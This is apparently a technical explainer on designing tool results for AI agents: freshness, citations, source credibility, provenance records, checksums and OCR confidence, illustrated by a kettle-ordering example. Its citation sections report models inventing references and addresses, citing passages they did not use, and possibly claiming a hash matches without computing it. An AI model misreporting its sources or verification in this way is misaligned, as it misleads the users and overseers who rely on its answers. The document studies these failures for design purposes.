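In the kettle example, the agent should check the stock again just before it reserves the kettles, particularly if the customer took three hours to confirm. A precondition on the reservation covers the short gap between the check and the reservation. Neither helps if the delivery van breaks down later, so the agent also needs updates on orders it has already placed. Merimi and colleagues had a model list the events that would disrupt each plan at the time of the decision, and code matched later notices against the list. This delivered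 92% of the notices that mattered and 20 of 96 misleading ones. Matching against all the background facts delivered every notice that mattered, but also 89 of the misleading ones.

### Seeing the date, comparing it and acting on it

The four studies left different amounts of work to the model.

| Study | Time information shown | Comparison left to the model | Change in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
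| Cheng and colleagues | The time of every message | The length of the pause against how fast the subject changes | More tool calls, both wanted and needless |
| Zhi and colleagues | A label reading "high_stale" | None | Possibly fewer wrong actions |
| Murshed | The year of each statement | One year against another | Far more correct answers |
| Merimi and colleagues | The times of the plan and the disruption | Whether the two overlap | Correct switches, plus needless ones in weaker models |

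Dates helped most in *StaleBench*, where the model only had to pick the later of two years and the right answer was already on the page. Timestamps helped much less in *TicToc*, where the model had to judge how quickly a subject changes and then make another tool call. The studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't show that the extra work caused the difference. But that explanation fits the finding that stating the elapsed time barely helped in *TicToc*, since the model still had to decide whether too much time had passed.

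Agents don't always use the correct value, even when they have retrieved it. In the hardest tasks of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the text retrieved from memory contained the latest correct value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Better retrieval hardly changed this.

None of these experiments gave an agent a single result that it had just fetched from an old copy, with an accurate as-of time and a chance to fetch again. An experiment could test this by having the stock tool return "units: 37" at 14:00 with one of three additions.

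| Addition | Old copy | Current figure |
|---|---|---|
| Times | as_of 06:10, retrieved_at 14:00 | as_of 13:59, retrieved_at 14:00 |
| Age | 470 minutes old | 1 minute old |
| Verdict | Too old for orders, fetch again | Recent enough for orders |

In half the runs, the agent would have to place an order for 30 kettles. In the other half, it would have to report the morning's opening stock, for which a figure from 06:10 is recent enough. If the agent fetches the figure again before ordering only when it sees the verdict, it is failing to make the comparison itself, and the tool should make it. If the agent ignores the verdict as well, a clearer timestamp won't help, and the stock service should refuse the order until the agent has a current figure.

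## Source identifiers and citations from retrieval tools

A current figure is still wrong if it comes from the wrong place, as the Leeds stock count did. The source matters even more when a tool returns text. Retrieval tools, such as the ranked search engines described earlier, often return passages from several publishers at once. The agent must decide which passages to rely on, and the customer may want to check the answer against the original.

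### What a tool can attach to a passage

Suppose the customer asks how long the warranty on a KT-40 kettle lasts. The tool could return this passage:

```json
{
  "id": "kt40-manual-7",
  "title": "KT-40 user manual",
  "publisher": "Northgate Appliances",
  "address": "manuals/kt-40",
  "version": "3",
  "published": "2026-02-10",
  "position": "page 14, paragraph 2",
  "text": "The warranty lasts two years from the date of purchase."
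}
```

| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| id | The agent can name this exact passage, and code can look it up |
| title | The agent can see which product the passage is about |
| publisher | The agent can tell the manufacturer's terms from a shop's summary |
| address | A person can open the original |
| version | A person can find the text as it stood, even after a revision |
| published | The agent can prefer newer terms |
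| position | A person can find the sentence without reading the whole manual |

The agent answers "two years from purchase" and writes the passage's id in a marker after the sentence. Code then finds that id among the passages the tool returned, removes the marker and shows the customer a link to page 14. In its guide to citation formatting, OpenAI recommends having the model write only the identifier and the developer's system work out the exact location, because models make more formatting errors when they handle both.

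A citation can point to a whole document, a block such as a paragraph, or a range of lines. OpenAI recommends blocks for most systems because line ranges are harder for models to cite, and if the citation is to a whole document, the reader has to search it for the supporting text.

### What current model interfaces carry

Anthropic's *Search results* describes a format that requires a source, a title and one or more blocks of text. The format has no field for publisher, date or version, so a developer has to write these into the text. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a second format, for whole documents, with an optional "context" field for metadata that Claude reads but can't cite.

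The search-result format also doesn't allow a tool result to mix search results with other content. A notice such as "this index holds manuals up to 2024" therefore has to go inside the text of one of the results, where Claude can cite it as though it came from the manual.

The table compares what a citation contains in five interfaces, including those of OpenAI, Google and the model developer behind Cohere's *RAG Citations*.

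| Interface | What the citation identifies in the source | Position in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, search results | Source, title, block numbers and the full text of those blocks | The part of the answer it supports |
| Claude, documents | Document, quoted text, and its characters, page or block | The part of the answer it supports |
| OpenAI web search | Address and title | Start and end characters |
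| Gemini with Google Search | Address and title | Start and end characters |
| Cohere | Document identifier, title and snippet | Start and end characters |

The two web-search formats show where a claim appears in the answer but not where its evidence appears on the page. The name "cited_text" can also mislead developers, because it holds the source's words in Anthropic's format, while a variable with the same name in Google's sample code holds part of the model's own answer. A developer who confused the two would show customers the model's claim as if it were evidence from the source.

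Claude writes each citation in an internal format, and code converts it into a position in the supplied document and copies the quoted text from there. Claude therefore can't misquote the passage in the citation's quoted-text field, and Anthropic says the feature won't return a citation to a document or location that the developer did not supply. Claude still chooses which passage to cite. Anthropic advises developers to check that every value in an answer has a citation, because the interface doesn't guarantee it.

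Developers who use OpenAI's citation markers have to reject bad identifiers in their own code. In a forum thread started by dragonek, developers describe broken markers in answers from GPT-5.4 mini. According to one reply, the model writes a second file number where it should close the marker, and that number is usually made up. The reply suggests a parser that keeps the first number and discards the rest.

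### Whether models weigh the source

Early evidence suggested that credibility had little effect on which sources models relied on. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models web pages that disagreed about a question. The models relied heavily on a page's relevance, and features that people value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, had little effect. Those features are part of the page's text, whereas later experiments have varied the source label.

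*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on pairs of tables about the same fictional person, place or product. The two tables disagreed on one fact, and the model had to choose which value to give. The researchers compared the probability of each answer with and without source labels, and ran every pair in both orders. All 13 models favored a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Eleven preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers also had more influence. Every source was fictional, so the models were responding to the kind of name rather than to knowledge of the publisher.

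A source's record of accuracy is better evidence than its name. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote scenarios in which two sources contradict each other. Later checks had confirmed seven of one source's eight earlier reports, and four of the other's eight. The researchers then swapped the two records and left everything else alone. If B is the second source's claim, the effect of the swap is

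share choosing B when its source has the better record − share choosing B when its source has the worse record.

These results cover six of the 13 models on 300 scenarios, with effects in percentage points. A model that always follows the better record scores 100, and one that ignores it scores zero. Separate tests varied when the reported events happened and which report came first in the text.

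| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of event time | Effect of text order, in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 25.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 68.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 44.2 | 8.2 |

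All six could say which source had the better record when asked, but only some took it into account when choosing. The benchmark doesn't define a right answer, though there seems to be little reason to prefer the source with the worse record when everything else is equal.

Instructions narrowed the gap in two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Restating the facts about the sources in the prompt raised the swap effect from 1.0 to 25.6 points in one model and from 4.6 to 13.6 in the other. Arranging the same facts in a structured record added little or nothing, but adding a rule for weighing evidence to that record raised the effect to about 65 points in both. In a smaller Qwen model, the effect stayed below one point throughout. A developer who adds a reliability field should therefore also tell the agent how to use it.

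Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one. If three shops copy the same wrong warranty terms, a search tool may return what looks like three confirmations. The tool can reduce this risk by grouping copies or naming their common original. Some models take shared origins into account. In one test by Zhang, Jiang and Lu, GPT-5.4's choices shifted by 75 points depending on whether two people relayed the same observation or two separate ones.

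Source labels don't always help. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) reports that a change adding source metadata raised the score on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, by 0.049, although no answer referred to the sources. The same change lowered the score by 0.040 on TempLAMA, which asks about facts that change over time. One suggested explanation is that credible source names make models more likely to answer from memory when the retrieved passages are insufficient.

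### Citations to sources that do not exist

Models invent many references when they cite from memory. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) tested six models on filling in missing citations in scientific papers. Depending on the model, 39.5% to 81.9% of the citations matched an entry in a publication database. In samples of 100 unmatched titles, 79% from GPT-5.1 and 97% from Claude 3.5 Haiku were invented or were wrong titles for real works. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose from a list of papers, and at most 1.2% of their initial citations didn't match any paper on the list. The tasks differ, but copying an identifier is plainly easier than recalling a reference, and code can reject an identifier that isn't on the list.

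Web addresses are harder to check because no such list exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested addresses cited by ten models and research agents from 2025 or earlier. They counted an address as invented if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy. They found that 3.0% to 13.3% of addresses were invented, and up to 6.6% more had once existed but gone offline. The archive has gaps, so some addresses counted as invented may have been real.

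The researchers then gave three models a tool that checks web addresses. The share of addresses that failed to open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of addresses, often because the site blocked automated visits. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, which is a reason to have the harness remove them.

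### Citations that do not support the claim

A citation can link to a working, relevant page that doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) covers reports with citations from 14 models on 130 research questions. Code fetched each cited page, and a model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim.

| Model | Link works | Relevant page | Claim supported |
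|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

More searching made the citations worse. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked, and the cited sources were still on topic.

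These figures are rough because model judges make mistakes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight judges against known answers. They scored between 0.649 and 0.750 on F1 when judging whether a source supported a claim. F1 penalizes both wrong approvals and missed ones, and a perfect score is 1. The judges in Onweller and colleagues' study also counted uncertain cases as failures.

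When a citation includes an exact quote, code can do part of the checking. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 medical questions from four clinical guidelines and attach a word-for-word quote to every claim. Code checked that each quote appeared in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting. A model then judged whether the quote alone supported the whole claim. The table gives each result as a share of all claims.

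| Model | Has a genuine quote | Quote fully supports the claim | After a search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

For the last column, the researchers searched the sections each model had read for quotes that supported the remaining claims. Claude Opus 5's score more than doubled, so its problem was mostly quoting too little rather than making claims the guidelines didn't support. An agent would make the same mistake if it wrote "two years, including the heating element" and quoted only the sentence about two years.

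### Citations to sources the model did not use

A model can also answer from memory and then cite a passage that happens to agree. The citation looks sound until the source changes. If the manufacturer cuts the warranty to one year, the agent may still answer "two years" and cite the new manual.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether models took their claims from the retrieved passages or from memory. They chose a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it in the passages with a false one and asked again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, and one that repeated the original had used its memory. Memory accounted for 1.2% of claims from the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 13.3% from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 15.7% from Llama 3.1 8B. The four larger models cited a passage for 89% to 100%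 of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims taken from the passages.

The rate depends on how implausible the false number is. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when a date was off by two to five years and 16.3% when it was off by 120 to 200 years. Some models may therefore have read the passage and rejected it.

An automatic check of whether the retrieved passages supported a claim did no better than chance at identifying answers the model gave from memory. The researchers also found no detector accurate enough to justify flagging claims. They tested only small open models, because the method needs token probabilities with and without the passages.

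The problem should be rarer for private data, which models can't have memorized. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the answer without any passages, 13.2% of its claims came from memory, compared with 2.9% when it could not.

In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 0.417 for the faithfulness of its citations, compared with 0.758 for a system that corrected them. The paper attributes the difference to answers from memory. That explanation is plausible, but a model that misread its sources would also score low, so a low score alone can't establish that a model answered from memory.

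### Readable names, stable codes and mix-ups

Long codes can be replaced with readable names, but Anthropic found that numbering the items from zero also helped Claude, so the length of the codes may be as much of a problem as their lack of meaning. In *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?*, about 40% of the gain on MuSiQue came from removing a noisy identifier field, a change made in the same step as adding the source metadata. A tool can give the model short identifiers and keep a private table that links each one to the full code.

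Short numbers that depend on position can end up pointing to the wrong source. OpenAI advises keeping the same identifier for the same source across runs, but Claude's citations number search results by their order in the whole request. If the harness deletes an old result to save space, every later result moves up, and a saved citation to "result 3" now points to a different document. The harness should instead save the source's address and version with the answer.

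Checking that a cited identifier exists won't catch a citation to the wrong source. For example, the KT-40 and the KT-400 may have almost identical manuals, and if the agent cites "kt400-manual-7" for the KT-40's warranty, the check will pass. When 20 passages are numbered 1 to 20, any wrong number in that range also matches a real passage. With random four-letter tags, a randomly garbled tag would match another passage only about once in 24,000 times, because there are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible tags. But random letters are harder to read, and they don't help if the agent copies the wrong tag correctly.

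Requiring a short quote beside the identifier catches more of these errors. Code can look for the quote in the cited passage, as in the medical study, and reject the citation if it isn't there. This check fails when both manuals contain the same sentence, so the tool should also return the product code as a separate field, and code should compare it with the product in the customer's question.

### Forged labels and undue authority

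Anyone can write "Source: Office for Product Safety" at the top of a web page. Such labels easily mislead models that favor official-sounding names, including names of agencies that don't exist. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that none of four vendors, including Amazon, OpenAI and Google, cryptographically secures the origin of the documents its retrieval tools search.

Leaving out the labels wouldn't make the agent neutral, because it would still respond to other cues. In one 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing the order of the reports shifted choices by 43.7 points. A safer approach is to separate what the tool observed from what the page asserts:

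```json
{
  "served_from": "kettle-deals.example",
  "page_claims_publisher": "Office for Product Safety",
  "publisher_verified": false
}
```

The tool fills in the address field from the connection it made, so text on the page can't change it. The address doesn't prove who runs the site. Proving that takes a registry of known publishers or a digital signature. Tools should also avoid verdicts on whether a source is reliable. Anthropic's sample document carries the label "This is a trustworthy document", which gives the model nothing to check and could just as easily be attached to a false document.

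An agent can trust a source too much even when its label is genuine. *AuthorityBench* (2026) measures a source's authority by PageRank, a score based on links from other pages, and reports that filtering sources by authority made answers markedly more accurate. But a large review site may have far more of these links than the manufacturer's support page, even though only the manufacturer sets the warranty. OpenAI's guide includes an optional prompt rule that more than half of citations should come from widely recognized outlets. This rule carries the same risk, although the guide adds that a source's quality depends on the context. For questions a shop answers every day, the developer can specify in advance which source to rely on: the manufacturer for warranties, the regulator for recalls and the warehouse for stock.

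## Provenance records, checksums and tying a result to its call

A provenance record lists the steps that produced a result. For a stock figure, it can show that the tool read a copy of the stock database saved at 06:10 and that a filter dropped some rows, whereas a source label might name only the database. Checksums and signatures help to show whether the data changed afterwards, and call identifiers show whether a result answers the agent's request.

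### The W3C PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM* (2013) provides a general vocabulary for such records and describes three kinds of item. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a set of rows. An activity, such as a query, takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organization or a program, so the term is much broader here than in "AI agent".

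Provenance records rely mostly on three relations. "Used" links an activity to an entity it drew on. "Was generated by" links an entity to the activity that produced it. "Was derived from" links an entity to an earlier one that it transforms, updates or builds on.

Suppose the stock tool reads the 06:10 copy, selects the rows for Scotland and then keeps only the kettles. The record would contain these items:

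| Item | Kind | What the record states about it |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of the stock database, 06:10 | Entity | Was generated by the morning copy job |
| Query, 14:00 | Activity | Used the snapshot and the query text |
| Stock rows for Scotland | Entity | Was generated by the query, was derived from the snapshot |
| Filter, 14:00 | Activity | Used the Scottish rows and the kettle's product code |
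| Returned rows | Entity | Was generated by the filter, was derived from the Scottish rows |
| Stock service | Agent | Was responsible for the query and the filter |

The returned rows can be traced through their derivations to a snapshot that was almost eight hours old. If the tool had queried Leeds by mistake, the wrong warehouse would appear in the query text.

The record shows that the rows came from an old copy only because it lists the 06:10 snapshot as a separate entity. If it named only "the stock database" as the source, it would be true but wouldn't show that the copy was old. W3C makes the same point with a car driven from Boston to Cambridge, where "car in Boston" and "car in Cambridge" can be two entities.

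A result also doesn't necessarily derive from everything used in the activity that produced it. In W3C's example, an artist mixes a paint but never applies it, so the painting does not derive from that paint even though the activity used it. Likewise, a query might open a table of prices and take nothing from it. The standard has no test for whether one thing derives from another, so the tool's developer has to decide.

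### Extending the record to prompts and model calls

PROV has no specific types for prompts or language models. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them for scientific workflows in which an AI agent makes some of the decisions. It represents prompts and responses as entities, each model call and tool run as an activity, and the AI agent as a kind of PROV agent. It also records the model's name, provider and settings.

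Developers capture these records with two small changes to their code. They put a marker called a decorator above each tool's function, so that the software saves the function's inputs and outputs whenever it runs. They also put a wrapper around the model that saves each prompt and response. If a tool calls a model, the software links the two activities. Because the software saves only what goes into and comes out of the tool, it would record the figure of 37 but not the 06:10 snapshot it came from, unless the stock service reported the snapshot.

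Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on a workflow that imitates the control of a metal 3D printer. For each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of possible settings, another step scores them, and GPT-4o chooses one. Each choice affects the next, so one error can spread through the rest of the part. Their five example queries included tracing a decision back to the first sensor reading, retrieving the prompt behind a surprising choice, and finding which later steps a faulty decision affected. They called this evaluation preliminary. It shows that the record can be used to answer such questions, but they did not measure how accurately people found errors with it or whether the agent made better choices.

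### Whether evidence supports a claim

A PROV record can be complete without showing whether the agent was right to rely on a result. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing agents and proposes nine relations for describing a run. Two of these, "supports" and "contradicts", have no counterpart in PROV because they compare the content of two items, not how the items were produced. The survey also separates relations by how someone could establish them.

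| Relation | Example from the kettle order | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Used | The query read the 06:10 snapshot | The software logs it |
| Derived from | The agent's summary repeats the figure in the rows | Compare the contents, or rely on the agent's own report |
| Depended on | With a different figure, the agent would have ordered another number | Run the step again with the result changed or removed |
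| Supports | The rows justify the claim "Scotland has at least 30 kettles" | A person or model reads both and judges |
| Contradicts | The warehouse's own page lists 12 kettles for the same time | The same |

A claim can derive from a result that doesn't support it, as when an agent reads rows showing "37 units in Scotland" and reports "37 units in Edinburgh". Similarly, a false entry in an agent's memory may cause an action without justifying it.

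More detailed logs would not supply the missing relations. Wang and colleagues point out that a log can show which results a step received, but only a rerun or a similar test can show which of them mattered. They recommend that developers of auditable agents log each step and use the rest of their budget to replay runs and judge evidence, instead of recording every token. They also treat a model's stated reasons as a self-report, since the model may cite a passage it did not use. This limits one PROV-AGENT query, which retrieves the model's response to find "the reasoning behind the decision".

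PROV's notion of invalidation is also too narrow for agents. In PROV, an invalidated entity no longer exists. An agent's record has to keep the 06:10 figure, because it explains the promise made to the customer, but mark it as unfit for new promises.

### What a checksum proves

A checksum is a short code computed from data. The strongest kind comes from a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a fixed-length digest and always produces the same digest from the same data. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest. According to *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models* (2026), experts widely consider it secure against practical attacks. The older SHA-1 is deprecated because researchers have found different inputs that produce the same digest.

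The stock service can send a digest with its rows. The harness recomputes the digest from the bytes it received, and a match shows that they are the bytes the service hashed. Even an added space changes the digest, so the harness has to run this check before it shortens or reformats the result.

The digest can reveal changes only in the data that went into it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) used SHA-256 to check that a saved agent run could restart from exactly the same state, which a fair rerun requires. It restored each saved state five times and compared the digests. It also changed single fields, such as a counter or the last message, in 15 states, and the digests exposed all 45 changes. The check could not detect anything that the saved state had left out. Similarly, a digest of Glasgow's rows will match even though Perth's rows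 are missing.

A plain digest also gives little protection against deliberate changes. Anyone can compute one, so a program that changes 37 to 77 on the way can attach a new digest that matches. A digital signature prevents this because the service signs the digest with a private key that only it holds, and the harness checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key issued these bytes, but the harness still needs a trustworthy way to learn whose key it is.

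| What happened | Digest sent with the data | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| A storage error changed a digit | Fails | Fails |
| A program changed the figure and attached a new digest | Passes | Fails |
| The service signed figures from the 06:10 copy | Passes | Passes |
| The service queried Leeds | Passes | Passes |
| A clerk miscounted the shelves | Passes | Passes |
| A queue delivered yesterday's signed reply again | Passes | Passes |

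The last four rows show why neither check establishes that the data are true, current or relevant. A signature does make the metadata harder to tamper with, as long as the service signs the as-of time, arguments and call identifier together with the rows. If it signs only the rows, another program can attach a newer time to them without invalidating the signature.

Provenance records need the same protection, particularly when an auditor has to rely on a log kept by the company under investigation. Wang and colleagues found no mention of signing or other protection against later changes in the descriptions of the provenance and logging systems they compared. Anyone who uses a record from those systems has to trust whoever stores it.

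### Why the model should not check the hash

If a harness shows the model the rows and the digest and asks whether they match, the model has to calculate the digest to find out. SHA-256 runs 64 rounds of calculation on each 512-bit block of data, and a mistake in any round will almost certainly produce a completely different digest. A model working through this in text has no realistic chance of finishing correctly, but it can easily write that the digest matches anyway.

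Memorized answers can make a model look more capable than it is. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) included hashing in a benchmark of when models need a tool. They note that a model may have memorized the MD5 digest of "hello", which appears in many programming tutorials, but cannot compute digests for new inputs. Their hardest hashing tasks use invented hash functions, so no model can have seen the answers. Nor can a model have memorized stock data that a tool returned this afternoon.

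Code can compute the digest almost instantly and without using tokens, so the harness should do the check and keep the 64-character digest out of the conversation. If the check fails, the harness should withhold the rows and fetch them again.

### Matching a result to its call

A genuine, signed result can still answer the wrong question. Zhi and colleagues, whose benchmark delivered real results to the wrong tasks, point to a vulnerability in a software kit for the Model Context Protocol that could send one client's correct response to another client. Three fields help to tie a result to its call:

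```json
{
  "call_id": "stock-7f31c9",
  "arguments_used": {
    "warehouses": ["Glasgow", "Perth"],
    "product": "KT-40"
  },
  "state_version": 812,
  "units": 37
}
```

The call identifier is a code that the harness creates for each call and the tool returns unchanged. The echoed arguments show what the service searched for. The state version counts changes to the stock data.

| Mix-up | Call identifier | Echoed arguments | State version |
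|---|---|---|---|
| A reply meant for another customer's task | Exposes it | Expose it only if the two calls had different arguments | Does not expose it |
| A late reply to an earlier attempt | Exposes it | Do not expose it | Exposes it only if the stock has changed |
| The service searched Leeds instead of Scotland | Does not expose it | Expose it | Does not expose it |
| The service read the 06:10 copy | Does not expose it | Do not expose it | Exposes it if the harness knows the current version |
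| Glasgow's and Perth's figures come from different moments | Does not expose it | Do not expose it | Exposes it if each figure has its own version |

Call identifiers have to be unique across all clients that share the service. If two clients both number their calls 1, 2, 3, one client could accept a stray reply to the other's third call as a reply to its own. Each attempt also needs its own call identifier, so that the harness can recognize a late reply to an earlier attempt. A retried reservation should carry a new call identifier but keep the same operation identifier.

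Echoed arguments are useful only if they come from the part of the system that ran the search. If a wrapper copies them from the agent's request, they will always match the request, even when the search ignored some of them. The people-search service described earlier ignored a company-size filter written as "51-200", but a copied request would have shown the filter as if it had been applied. A list of the filters the service actually applied would have shown that company size was missing.

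The harness can compare identifiers and arguments before the model sees a result. In one test by Zhi and colleagues, matching identifiers kept every stray result from the model, whereas single-use tickets and state counters let the model read the result but blocked the action that followed. Blocking the result earlier also keeps stray figures out of the agent's answers, which checks on actions can't do. As with coverage checks, the harness can only compare the reply with the call, so it would miss an agent that requested Leeds when the customer asked about Scotland.

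### Who reads the record

People read most provenance records after a run, to explain a failure or check who was responsible. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*, use a language model to let scientists query these records in ordinary words. The model writes a database query from a summary of the fields, because the raw records would soon fill its context window. The paper's sample record, for a single chemistry calculation, includes the inputs, outputs, start and end times, status, machine name and processor load. An agent deciding whether to promise 30 kettles would not need most of these fields.

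Code can also read provenance during a run. For example, Wang and colleagues describe a system called Agent-Sentry that tracks whether the values in a sensitive tool call came from an untrusted source.

There is much less evidence about giving provenance to the agent itself. The closest test is *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026), which examines whether models notice that several web pages repeat a single source. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of page sets about fictional claims. The sets in each pair differed only in two citation links, so that every page in one set led back to the same origin, while the pages in the other rested on two independent origins. The researchers counted how often a model stated the claim as established fact, and separately asked it which origins the pages had. The table covers seven of the 12 models, and each number is out of 100.

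| Model | Identified the shared origin when asked | Stated as fact, shared origin | Stated as fact, independent origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 100 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91 | 89 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 | 68 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84 | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 99 | 99 |

Only the first three changed their answers decisively when the links changed. GPT-4.1 and Gemini could usually identify the shared origin, but they still stated the claim as fact almost as often as when the origins were independent.

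Giving a model a verdict on the type of source worked much better than giving it the citation links from which it could reach that verdict itself. Of 30 claims with a weak origin, GPT-4o-mini stated 22 as fact when it received the full map of citations, 6 when it received the list of origins, and none when it received the verdict. In another test, four inexpensive OpenAI models wrote answers from a short briefing and a correct verdict, without seeing the pages. They stated none of 400 weak claims as fact and accepted all 384 well-supported ones. The verdict worked as well in a fixed English sentence as in a JSON field.

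The models followed wrong verdicts almost as consistently as correct ones. When a weaker model had labelled the sources incorrectly, the answering models stated the weak claim as fact in 159 of 164 cases. Jiao and colleagues therefore say that reliability now depends on whichever component judges the sources.

Labels alone had a smaller effect on actions. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 450 tasks that each had one correct next action. The study added a statement to the prompt and changed only its label, from a trusted current source to an untrusted external one. When the statement conflicted with the correct action, the new label changed the model's choice in 5.4% of cases. The choice went from wrong to right in 4.0% of cases and from right to wrong in 1.2%. When the statement agreed with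 the correct action, the new label changed 1.7% of choices.

The models were usually right whatever the label, which left limited room for improvement. Still, a conflicting statement marked as untrusted raised the error rate from 6.7% to 9.5%. Without an explicit policy on which sources could determine the action, the error rate with such statements was 14.9%. As with the records of source accuracy in the previous section, models used the information better when they also had a rule for using it.

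In both experiments, the researchers wrote the provenance into the prompt as text. Neither experiment tested whether an agent given the PROV record of a tool result would trace the figure back to an old snapshot and fetch a new one. Until someone runs that test, a tool designer has little reason to put the whole record in the context window. The stock service can store the record for auditors and use code to turn the relevant part into a sentence, such as "These figures come from a copy saved at 06:10, not from the live database." It can also include a reference to the stored record so that a person can check the sentence later.

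## Confidence scores from search, text recognition and speech recognition

A provenance record can show that a stock figure came from a scanned delivery note, but not whether the software read the note correctly. Text recognition software has to guess at smudged digits, and speech recognition software at unclear words. Both usually return a confidence score with each guess. Search engines also score each passage, but that score means something different.

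### What each number measures

BM25, a common way of ranking passages, gives a passage points for each query word it contains, with more points for rarer words. The total has no fixed maximum and tends to rise with query length. Other methods convert the query and the passage into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. Neither score is the probability that the passage contains the answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the best similarity score for a question ranged from -0.165 to 0.918. Questions for which retrieval failed received a score of zero, so a failed search scored higher than the weakest match. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) compared BM25 scores for irrelevant documents with a language model's estimates of their relevance, and found rank correlations of only 0.26 and 0.28.

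Recognition software usually bases its confidence score on the probability it assigned to the text it chose. Speech recognizers score each word, while text recognizers score a region of the page, which may be a whole line, so one doubtful digit may hardly lower the score.

A missing word has no score, so if a recognizer drops "not" from "do not send the kettles", every remaining word can still score highly. A score may also measure something other than what the agent needs to know. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) found that an object detector's confidence barely changed when the target disappeared behind a wall, because the detector responded to similar objects nearby. Likewise, a text recognizer's score of 0.99 for "37" can be justified even if the delivery note belongs to the wrong warehouse.

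### Calibration

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the usual definition of calibration, that among predictions made with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Suppose a recognizer reads 100 regions from delivery notes and gives each region one of two confidence scores.

| Score | Regions | Read correctly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 54 (90%) | 5 points |
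| 0.80 | 40 | 24 (60%) | 20 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of regions:

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 points.

The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, 20 points. It matters because a low average can hide a small group of very misleading scores.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. If a text recognizer reads 78 of 100 regions correctly and scores every region 0.78, its calibration error is zero, but the scores don't help anyone find the 22 mistakes.

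Calibration differs greatly between products. *Confidence-Aware Document OCR Error Detection* (Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues, 2024) tested six text recognition systems on four sets of forms, receipts and similar documents. The expected calibration error was 1.1 to 3.6 points for the systems from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and 10.3 to 22.6 points for two open-source systems, EasyOCR and PaddleOCR.

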